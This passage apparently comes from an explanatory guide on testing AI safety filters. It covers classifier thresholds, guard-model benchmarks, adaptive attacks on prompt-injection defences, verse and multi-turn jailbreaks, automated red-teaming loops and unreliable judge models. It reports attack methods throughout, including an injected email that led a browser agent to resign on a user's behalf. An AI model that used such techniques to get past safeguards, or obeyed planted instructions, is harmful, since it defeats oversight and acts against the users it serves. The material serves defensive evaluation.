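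Anthropic reported that, in its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now get answers from Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and health professionals should get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

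The announcement gives no miss rate for either the old or the new classifier, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold. In the invented example at the start of this section, moving the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts false positives by 86% and raises misses 17-fold. A better classifier could achieve the same cut with no extra misses. Anthropic wrote that its new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and carving out harmless uses in the training data is a sensible way to improve a classifier. Anthropic also wrote that it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean 99.9% or 95% of the time.

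A developer can't easily measure its miss rate from live traffic. In the example with 10 million exchanges, ten harmful ones get through each day, and only about one in ten random samples of 100,000 passed exchanges would contain any of them. But Anthropic could run both classifiers on the same set of harmful requests and publish both results without revealing the requests.

### Different thresholds for different users

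Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September with the new biology classifier. The August announcement applied the 85% reduction to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeats the figure for a much narrower category, triggers on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. Both figures compare the new classifier with the one at Fable 5's launch, so the September figure is not a further improvement.

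Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's filter blocked. A filter looks more precise after its owner permits something it used to block, even if the classifier hasn't improved. Requests for code that exploits vulnerabilities and for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) still go to an Opus model. Anthropic also said that it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 is more capable, and that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

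Both percentages are self-reported, and neither counts people who gave up. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a routing company, whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. If the users a filter annoys most leave, the average number of interventions per session falls even though the filter hasn't improved.

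No single threshold suits both a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous new account. Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* proposes a programme that would give academics and nonprofit workers access without the safeguards on AI research. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic offers vetted professionals more permissive filters. Harmful requests should be rarer among people whose identity and work the company has checked, and blocking those people does more harm, so they warrant a higher threshold. Deciding whom to admit, and how quickly, is difficult. When Fable 5.1 came out, Mythos 5.1, the version with looser filters, was available only to a set of organisations in the United States, so biologists elsewhere still had to work with Fable's stricter filters.

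## Testing a filter against people who adapt to it

After choosing a threshold, a filter's owner still has to find out what gets past it. The simplest way is a fixed test, which runs the filter on a list of existing prompts and counts the mistakes. Fixed tests are easy to repeat, so they are good for comparing two versions of a filter or noticing that an update has broken something. A filter that misses old attacks probably won't stop new ones, but catching old attacks is much weaker evidence that it will, because attackers can use prompts that aren't on the list.

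### Old prompts and new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts. Public collections supplied 1,300 of them, and Young wrote the other 145, most of which present a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Young reports that all the models did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

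However, the two sets also differ in their share of harmless conversations, which make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The last two columns below remove this effect by counting only the harmful prompts. They are calculated from Young's totals, and the ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

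| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so the mix of prompts explains its entire 26-point drop in accuracy. Young suggests that the older Granite model may be the better choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell least. However, Granite caught only about half the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones, which is not much better than chance.

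Part of that model's trouble was that in 11.1% of its responses it seemed to answer the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's guard model did so in 13.6%. If the software around the filter treats a missing verdict as "safe", a harmful request goes through to the main model.

The two guard models that did best on the public prompts really did do worse on the new ones. Qwen3Guard caught nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones, a drop far larger than the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the new set.

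### Contamination and other explanations

One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test prompts or close copies. The model may then recognise a prompt without having learned what makes it harmful. Public jailbreak collections are an obvious source of training examples, and the largest one in Young's test dates from 2022 and 2023.

To estimate roughly how much contamination a 90% catch rate would require, suppose Qwen3Guard catches every prompt it was trained on and a third of the others. If it was trained on a share m of the harmful public prompts, it catches m + (1 − m)/3 of them, which equals 90% when m is 85%. That is a large share, though not impossible for collections that anyone can download.

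The new prompts may also be harder, or less clearly harmful. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). A filter that lets this question through isn't obviously wrong. Young also acknowledges choosing attack styles that seemed likely to work, and concedes that the test can't prove contamination.

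A tester could check whether a filter has memorised the public test prompts by writing new ones in the same style. If the filter caught the new prompts as often as the public ones, memorisation would not be the main problem. If it caught far fewer, memorisation had probably inflated its public score.

### The same requests in verse

Another approach is to change only the form of the requests. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 1,200 harmful prompts from a public benchmark as verse. They then sent both versions to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 8.1% of the prose prompts got an unsafe answer, compared with 43.1% of the verse ones. Twenty poems the researchers wrote by hand got unsafe answers 62% of the time.

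The effect of using verse instead of prose varied widely between developers. The attack success rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. "Universal" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

Larger models in the same family often did worse. In the GPT-5 family, attacks written in verse succeeded 1.5% of the time against the smallest model, 3.7% against the middle one and 6.1% against the largest. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand the poems well enough to find the request in them. This fits the explanation by Wei and colleagues that disguising a request helps only if the model can decode it.

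The study didn't test a version of the requests reworded in plain prose, so it can't show whether verse matters or whether any unfamiliar wording would work as well. Three of the 25 models tested also graded the answers by majority vote, and one of those three had written the verse. Human annotators labelled 600 of the answers and mostly agreed with the votes. But an answer could count as unsafe merely for going along with a harmful request, so 43.1% isn't the share of answers that would have helped anyone do harm.

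The researchers tested models with their default settings and did not examine separate filters, but the result is still a warning about test design. Testing DeepSeek's models only in prose would have put their failure rate at about 10%, while switching to verse raised it to 72%. Developers can now train on verse as well, which would add poems to the fixed list.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

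An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

Most of the original evaluations had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. For example, MetaSecAlign's developers reported a success rate of 2%, and Data Sentinel's reported that it missed almost nothing. The adaptive attacks did far better:

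| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in a prompt | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
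| Protect AI | Separate filter | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate filter | 94% |
| Model Armor | Separate filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers followed each defence's own test set-up where they could. For Data Sentinel, the figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The rates for the first two defences and the four filters come from tests on AI agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

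Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant mainly to stop jailbreaks, and neither is a separate filter. The researchers tested the four filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so the study is indirect evidence about filters that block users' requests for dangerous information. Three of the four are also small classifiers, built on an early language model called BERT, that judge only the incoming text.

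The attackers worked under favourable conditions. After each try against a filter, their automated search received the filter's confidence score and could use it to improve the next try. It had up to 800 tries per scenario but rarely needed that many. In scenarios where it succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries was between 21 and 46, depending on the filter. Against some of the other defences, the researchers trained a language model to attack and gave it a description of the defence.

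A fixed attack on the same four filters had succeeded in 0% to 28% of scenarios. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios.

PIGuard withstood attacks better than the other filters, but agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of their ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a filter. A test that reported only attacks would not have shown this drop.

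### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They let participants watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their attacks, but didn't tell them whether it had a defence. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in all of them, whereas the search succeeded in 69%.

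This comparison favours the people because there were so many of them. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of beating a defence, at least one succeeds 99.4% of the time. The search ran only once on each scenario. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

But the collective result may matter more to an owner, because real attackers are also numerous and vary in skill, and the best can share what they find. The researchers recommend testing with both people and automated attacks, since neither finds everything.

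The share of all submissions that succeeded is less useful. With PromptGuard in place, that share rose for five of the six models, from 9.3% to 23.8% in one case. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or some of them may have resubmitted variations on an attack that had already worked. It's unlikely that the filter itself made attacks easier.

### What carries over to deployed filters

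The results apply most directly to filters that anyone can download, because attackers can practise on their own copy and see its scores. Three of the four filters in the study can be downloaded.

A hosted filter normally returns a block or an answer, not a score, and its developer can ban attackers. These obstacles may not be enough to stop an attack. If the developer closed an account after ten blocked tries, an attack that took 22 tries would use up two or three accounts. The search would need more tries without scores, but the study doesn't show how many more.

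When attackers can be banned, a defence that counts as broken in the table can still be worth having if it lowers the chance of success on each try. In the contest, MELON cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Assuming independent tries, an attacker with ten of them would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once without MELON and a 4% chance with it. MELON didn't help this much with every model, and for one version of GPT-5 the success rate rose slightly.

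Companies also rely on several layers of safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by The Indian Express said of the company's own that "Bypassing one doesn’t bypass the others." Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters. Similar classifiers are likely to miss the same attacks, so adding more of them may achieve little. Account monitoring looks for different evidence, so it should add more protection than another similar filter. The newspaper also reported that experts have doubts about monitoring, because companies have to watch a huge amount of activity and don't want to ban legitimate users.

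Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could withstand a strong attacker, not how much it would cost to break. That standard is sensible for a researcher who claims that a defence is robust, since a defence that depends on attackers being ignorant or poor may fail once they aren't. But an owner who wants to make attacks too expensive for most people needs to know the cost.

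### Hours of expert work as a measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts took 10 minutes to break the earlier system and over 7 hours to break the later one. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

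The UK government called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement", but it rests on one test of each system. Suppose, as a simple model, that a tester is equally likely to succeed in any minute of work. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the later one takes at least r times as long as the earlier one is

1/(1 + r)

Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the chance is 1/43, or about 2%. The later system was therefore probably harder to break. But the tests are very poor evidence of how much harder, because the same model gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1,600 for the ratio of the average times.

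The improvement also didn't extend to everything. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, put the time at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break. The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its robustness.

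In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest. The Decoder reported that the testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acts as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

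It would be a mistake to conclude that safeguards got slightly worse because 7 hours became 6. The earlier figure is for biology and the later one for cybersecurity, where honest and harmful requests are harder to tell apart. Even for a single system, the number of hours depends on several things besides the filter:

- Skill. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable jailbreak. A novice who gets a finished one from somebody else needs hardly any time.
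- Public knowledge. The 10-minute test used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour test required a new jailbreak. If someone published the second jailbreak and the developer didn't fix it, the next tester might also need only minutes.
- Tools. An expert can start an automated search and go home. Eight hours of computing may then count as ten minutes of expert time, so a falling number of hours can reflect better tools instead of a weaker filter.
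- The definition of success. The final version of Anthropic's newer classifiers lasted 30 hours if six answers out of eight count as a universal jailbreak, but more than 1,736 hours if only all eight do.

Hours are still more useful to an owner than a block rate, because they can be converted into a cost. At an assumed $200 an hour, 7 hours of expert work costs $1,400, which would deter casual users but not a well-funded group. A developer could make the measure much more useful by having several testers of known skill attack each version independently and publishing all their times, including those of testers who gave up.

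### Judging a claim of robustness

A claim such as "our filter blocks 99% of jailbreaks" is hard to interpret without answers to five questions:

- Who attacked? A list of old prompts can't adapt, and a developer's own staff may share the blind spots of the people who built the filter. Skilled outsiders with a reward at stake are better. The number of participants can mislead, since only three people in the contest with over 500 participants attempted all 29 scenarios.
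- With what access? The attackers should know at least as much about the filter as real attackers could learn, and be able to try at least as often. If they also saw its scores and faced no bans, their failure is stronger evidence for the filter, but their success is weaker evidence against a hosted version.
- For how long? A useful answer gives hours of work, number of tries and computing power. It also helps to know whether attackers were still making progress when the test ended.
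- Against which goals? The developer should specify whether attackers were after a single answer or a universal jailbreak, and report the share of harmless requests that the filter blocked at the same threshold.
- Who graded? Automated graders can be fooled. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model earned a high score by getting its target to repeat a meaningless string, which didn't show that the defence had failed. The researchers therefore checked all the attacks by hand. If language models did the grading, people should have checked at least a sample, including answers that the models had marked as safe.

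## Using AI systems to attack a filter

People who are good at breaking filters are scarce and expensive to hire. In automated red-teaming, an AI system attacks the filter instead, so a developer can run thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them after every change.

Suppose the school wants to know whether its revision chatbot still gives away Friday's exam answers. It could set up the following loop:

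1. Staff choose goals, such as getting the chatbot to confirm the answer to question 4.
2. An attacker model writes an attempt for each goal.
3. A program sends the attempt to the chatbot, with the filter switched on, and records the reply.
4. A judge model, which has the answer key, scores the reply.
5. The attacker model receives the reply and the score, and writes another attempt.
6. A program keeps the successes, discards near-copies and passes the rest to whoever repairs the filter.

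The attacker can learn in two ways in step 5. The first is to read its earlier attempts and the replies before writing the next one. The second is reinforcement learning, in which software changes the attacker model itself so that it writes more attempts like those that scored well. Reinforcement learning takes more computing power, but the attacker keeps what it has learned when it moves on to another goal.

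### Attackers that repeat one success

In 2022, Anthropic released 38,961 attacks from manual red-teaming, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write 500,000 questions for a DeepMind chatbot. The model's only prompt was the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. A classifier rated 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

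Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. It drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked, so training led the attacker to repeat the question. A developer who counted successful attacks would have seen thousands, most of which exposed the same flaw in the chatbot. Penalizing the attacker during training for straying from the original model's way of writing kept its questions more varied but reduced the success rate.

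OpenAI researchers tried to get both. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated the choice of goals from the training of the attacker. A language model first turned thousands of old red-teaming prompts into specific goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal. After the first attempt, its reward was roughly

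reward = success × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

An exact copy of a successful attack earns no reward, because the second factor is zero. Beutel and colleagues included brevity because the attacker could otherwise make its attempts look different by padding them with irrelevant text.

The method was tested against GPT-4 Turbo on 654 new goals, with ten attempts at each. In the table, a variety score of 0 would mean all the attacks had the same style.

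| What the attacker's training rewarded | Unsafe replies | Variety of style | Replies that met the stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 96% | 0.05 | 0% |
| Success and novelty (an earlier method) | 69% | 0.21 | 1% |
| Success at specific goals | 89% | 0.31 | 15% |
| Success at specific goals, and a different style each time | 79% | 0.48 | 3% |

An untrained attacker had even more variety, at 0.67, but succeeded only 1% of the time. The new method thus improved on both extremes, but the last column shows that its attacks mostly did not match their assigned goals. If the goal was advice on laundering money, the attack might get the model to write an insult instead, which OpenAI's moderation classifier would still count as unsafe.

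This is probably because the researchers averaged the moderation score and the score for the specific goal, so an attacker that ignored the goal could still earn half marks. Multiplying the two scores would have prevented that, but the attacker might then have succeeded too rarely to learn anything. In a separate experiment on prompt injection, only the specific goal counted, and the trained attackers met it 32% to 42% of the time.

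Attacks can also become repetitive again later in training. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), which proposes another method for producing varied attacks, rewarding attacks for differing from past ones encourages variety at first but works less well as training continues.

### Attackers that respond to a refusal

A test that allows the attacker only one message per goal can make a system look much safer than it is. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured this effect on AI agents in 21 scenarios. In one, the agent must not reveal a password. In another, it assesses research papers and must not believe a forged reviewer's score. Three models played both attacker and defender in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could read every earlier reply, while the defender started afresh each round.

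| Defender | Attacker succeeds in the first round | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract of *Adaptive Adversaries* gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising in the last round, so a longer test would probably have found more.

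An attacker with 15 tries should succeed more often than an attacker with one, even if it learns nothing from earlier tries. To separate the effect of extra tries from the effect of learning, Jain and colleagues reran three scenarios with 15 tries in every contest. Attackers that could see their earlier tries won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none in about 540 tries. A developer that tests a filter with a list of independent prompts may therefore find no successful attacks, however long the list is.

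Memory helped the defender too. In another experiment, attackers won 57% of contests against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds, but 31% against one with that memory. This supports FAR.AI's advice to give filters the conversation history. But an attacker can open a new conversation, so the developer would have to keep the history of all conversations on an account.

The defenders also had different weaknesses. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defender, Claude Opus 4.6 lost half of the password contests, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Gemini. In the paper-reviewing scenario, Gemini lost 43% and Opus lost none. An average over all 21 scenarios does not show either weakness. Using three attacker models instead of one uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks, but took three times as many contests.

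These tests examined agents facing planted instructions, not filters facing users who want dangerous information. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) examined ordinary jailbreaks, using as attackers four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each attacker received general advice on persuasion and one of 70 harmful requests, then talked to each of nine target models for ten turns. Three judge models scored the targets' replies from 0 to 5.

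The reported success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score in at least one of 36 pairings of attacker and target. Even if each pairing had only an independent 10% chance of success, a request would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. With four attackers trying, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only 2.9% of the requests, while DeepSeek-V3 gave one to 90%.

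The conversations mattered, because when the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than 4.3% of them. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker, only four of 900 replies got the top score. They concluded that reasoning is essential for high success rates, but that is too strong a claim to base on one comparison. Other researchers have achieved high success rates with non-reasoning models by using more elaborate attack methods.

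Even the reasoning models had faults as attackers. Qwen3 often revealed its plans to its target, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after detecting that it had succeeded.

Hagendorff and colleagues weakened these attacks by adding the same short, human-written instruction to every message, telling the target to refuse firmly if anything earlier had pushed towards harm. In a test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages then led to a top-scoring reply. But the researchers didn't measure how many harmless requests the instruction would block, and the attacker hadn't adapted to it. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack to another defence that adds protective text, the attack succeeded in 98% of cases.

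Jain and colleagues got more mixed results from a paragraph that told agents to trust their original task over later additions. It cut the attack success rate from 41% to 26% across six scenarios. In the two scenarios that relied on forged authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none in 90. In the password scenario, attacks succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

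### How much a stronger attacker helps

The choice of attacker model strongly affects a test's results. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested over 600 combinations of 22 attackers and 29 targets, using four attack methods. The attacker had up to 25 tries for each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers first used about 1,500 harmful examples to remove the attackers' own safety training, so that the attackers wouldn't refuse to take part.

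Success depended strongly on the gap in general ability between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score s, written as a share of correct answers, with the logit function, logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a gain of a few points means more. Their typical target followed the line

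logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.79

If the attacker and target have the same score, the attack would succeed about 31% of the time. An attacker with a score of 60% would succeed about 8% of the time against a target with a score of 80%. If the two swapped roles, the success rate would be about 71%.

Panfilov and colleagues also used the line to predict how often human red-teamers will succeed, assuming that a human red-teamer is equivalent to a model that scores 89.8%. The predicted success rate is 64% against a target that scores 80%, but only 11% against one that scores 95%. If this forecast is right, people will become less useful as testers as models improve, and developers will have to rely on AI attackers.

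There are good reasons to doubt it. Skill at academic questions is a poor measure of skill at jailbreaking, and people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which the tested attack methods don't do. Human experts also keep finding universal jailbreaks in leading systems. In the UK AI Security Institute's competition data, general ability explained little of the variation in robustness.

The formula also leaves out the developer's safety effort. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training was the reason. Training a weak model to attack could also make it much better at jailbreaking than its score suggests. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, cites work where trained attackers with only a billion parameters jailbroke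 much larger models. So a developer can't assume that its filter is safe from small models.

### An attacker with inside information

A developer can also give its own AI attacker information that outsiders lack. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser whose AI agent can read pages, click and type for the user, which exposes it to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find working injections before criminals do.

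The attacker sends a draft attack to a simulator, which predicts what the browser agent would do and returns the agent's actions and private reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to users. The simulator's feedback is much more informative than learning only that an attempt failed, because the reasoning may reveal what made the agent suspicious. The attacker can revise the draft several times before submitting a final version.

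In one attack it found, an email planted in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that other attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies absent from its human red-teaming and from outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

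This is good evidence that an AI attacker can find things people have missed. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so it is unclear how much safer Atlas became.

### When the judge miscounts

Nobody can read every reply when an attacker makes thousands of attempts, so a judge model usually counts the successes. The judge's mistakes matter most when the filter is good. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 50 succeed. If the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures, it flags 45 real successes and about 497 failures. Only 8% of the roughly 542 flagged attempts are real successes, and the measured attack success rate is 5.4% instead of the true 0.5%.

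The same judge would give these results for other filters:

| Real successes in 10,000 attempts | Successes the judge reports | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 50 | about 542 | 8% |
| 500 | 925 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% |

A perfect filter and one with 50 real failures look almost the same. For a very weak filter, the judge's errors hardly matter.

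If the judge's error rates are known, a developer can correct the total:

real rate = (reported rate − false flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false flag rate)

In the example, this gives (5.425% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 0.5%. But when successes are rare, a small error in the false flag rate greatly changes the corrected result. If the rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the same report would imply about 108 successes instead of 50. Checking the judge on 400 failed attempts would only narrow the estimate of its false flag rate to between about 3% and 7%. For a strong filter, it's better to have people read everything the judge flagged. At five minutes each, 542 replies would take about 45 hours.

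FAR.AI checked the judge behind its leaderboard against human labels for 400 replies from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the judge flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In the example above, it would flag 38 of the 50 real successes, miss the other 12, and also flag about 229 failures.

In biology, the judge missed 33% of the successes. If this judge alone did the scoring, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The sample contained equal numbers of replies that the judge had and hadn't flagged, so the judge's error rates in an ordinary test could differ. Even so, a judge like this could make a filter look safer than it is.

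Some judges are also easy to fool. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. Adding harmless framing around a harmful text, without changing the text, made general chat models reverse their verdict 57% to 100% of the time. One sentence of refusal at the start was often enough. A classifier trained for judging reversed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time, but an attack that used the classifier's internal workings fooled it in 21 of 30 cases.

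A judge can err even when no one is trying to fool it. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, Grok 3 added disclaimers, such as a note that the answer was fictional, to 60% of its replies. A judge that mistakes a disclaimer for a refusal would miss harmful replies like these.

Using several judges helps only if they agree. In the 2025 preprint of *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, average agreement between the three judges was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two judges that would agree half the time by chance would have a kappa of 0.52 if they actually agreed 76% of the time. Some disagreement comes from unclear definitions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six judges, counts partly successful attacks as successes, but a developer that counts only complete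 answers would report a lower success rate from the same replies.

An attacker trained to get high scores from a judge may learn to fool the judge instead of the filter. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem. When the goal has a fixed form, an ordinary program can replace the judge, as in most of the contests run by Jain and colleagues. For example, the program can search a reply for a password. But Jain and colleagues found that even these checks sometimes miss a secret that the agent gives away while refusing.

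The judge that guides the attacker can be weaker than the one that counts the successes. Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger judge was better at picking the most promising attempt. But when they checked all 25 attempts afterwards, the success rate was almost the same whether a weak or a strong judge had guided the attacker. A developer can therefore use a weak judge during the search and save the stronger one for the final check.

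### Goals and tactics that the loop leaves out

The loop searches only for harms somebody put on the list of goals. The school's attacker could try prompts in 50 languages to get the exam answers and never try to get Maya's grade. Having a language model write the goals makes the list longer, but the model may leave out the same harms as the people who prompted it.

The goals may also differ greatly from what criminals want. In their prompt injection experiment, Beutel and colleagues deliberately asked for random and irrelevant goals, such as getting the model to say that the user had won a car. Such goals help test whether a model follows planted instructions, but a real attacker would be more interested in stealing the user's money. A developer can keep its goals realistic by copying them from misuse in its own traffic. OpenAI says it can feed real attackers' tactics into its loop this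 way. A judge can also give full marks to a detailed answer that is wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some of the harmful answers for accuracy but couldn't check them all.

An attacker model may also stick to tactics that people already know. Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond the tactics they had supplied. Panfilov and colleagues note that people discovered several effective methods, including splitting a request into parts, that automated attacks tend not to find on their own. Some models refuse to write certain attacks, which Jain and colleagues give as a reason to keep human testers. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group beat the automated search.

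Human and AI testing were already producing different results in 2022. Perez and colleagues found that 36% of the human-written questions in their comparison set were themselves offensive, while the figure for their AI attackers was between 2.3% and 19%. Both kinds of tester also got offensive replies to innocent questions. Those failures matter to ordinary users but are less informative about what a determined attacker could do.

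### Whether cheap attacks favour the defender

Attackers can also use AI systems to search for weaknesses in a filter. The attacking models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study needed only written instructions, and anyone can download a capable model and remove its safety training. But the developer can search first and fix the weaknesses it finds before release.

A simple model shows how much this is worth. Suppose a hole in a filter works for a share p of attempts. The developer makes D attempts before release and closes every hole it finds, and attackers make A attempts afterwards. The chance that the hole survives testing and an attacker then finds it is

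(1 − p)^D × (1 − (1 − p)^A)

An obvious hole rarely survives testing, and attackers rarely find an extremely obscure one. The most dangerous holes lie in between. The table gives the chances for holes of that most dangerous kind, assuming that they are independent of each other:

| Attackers' attempts compared with the developer's | Chance that attackers get one particular hole | Chance that they get at least one of 20 |
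|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 3.5% | 51% |
| The same number | 25% | 99.7% |
| Ten times as many | 72% | Almost 100% |

If each attempt takes a tenth of the resources and both sides make ten times as many, these chances stay the same. The dangerous holes are then ten times harder to hit, but an attacker is as likely as before to find each one first. Easier attacks therefore favour whichever side makes more attempts. Attackers also have a large advantage because they need only one success. As the last column shows, even if a developer makes ten times as many attempts as all the attackers together, there is about an even chance that an attacker will find at least one hole first.

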